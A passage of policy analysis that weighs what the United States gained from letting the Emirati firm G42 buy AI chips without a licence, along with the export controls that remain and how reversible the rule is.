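On balance, Washington has more to withhold than Abu Dhabi. But a president who values Emirati investment and wartime help may not want to use that advantage, and Emirati officials have dealt with him long enough to judge whether he would.

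### What Washington got for the July upgrade

A Just Security article argues that it is "not clear what the United States got in return" for letting G42 buy chips without a licence. The article mentions the reported promise of American ownership, but finds no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It contrasts this with the administration's usual insistence on getting something for everything it gives, and predicts that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other countries will ask for the same treatment.

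The best reply is that the UAE had already made its concessions. G42 had removed Huawei equipment and given up its Chinese investments, and in the spring of 2026 the State Department described G42's controlled computing environment as "already operational." The UAE had then supported the United States in a war while Iran was attacking the UAE's territory. On this view, the upgrade rewarded past actions, and the April deadline kept some pressure on G42 to do more.

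Washington also gave up less than the critique suggests. The restrictions on buyers with Chinese parent companies and on training models for Chinese military intelligence still apply, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes. BIS's November restriction on remote access probably covers G42 as well.

This reply is more convincing about what Washington kept than about what it gained. The surviving controls applied before July and apply in other countries too, so the UAE did not concede them in return for the upgrade. Until November, they also did not cover an ordinary Chinese company that rented G42's chips to train a commercial model. G42 had already received something for most of its earlier concessions, including Microsoft's investment and the November 2025 chips. The new contribution in July was mainly Emirati support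 in the war, along with a renewed promise to invest and a reported promise to sell. That support was valuable, but it does not help identify who is using the chips.

The upgrade may not last, either. BIS made the rule without Congress, and a later administration could reverse it the same way. Just Security describes the rule as vulnerable if relations in the region or the leadership in Washington change. That prospect gives G42 a reason to buy as many chips as it can while the rule lasts.
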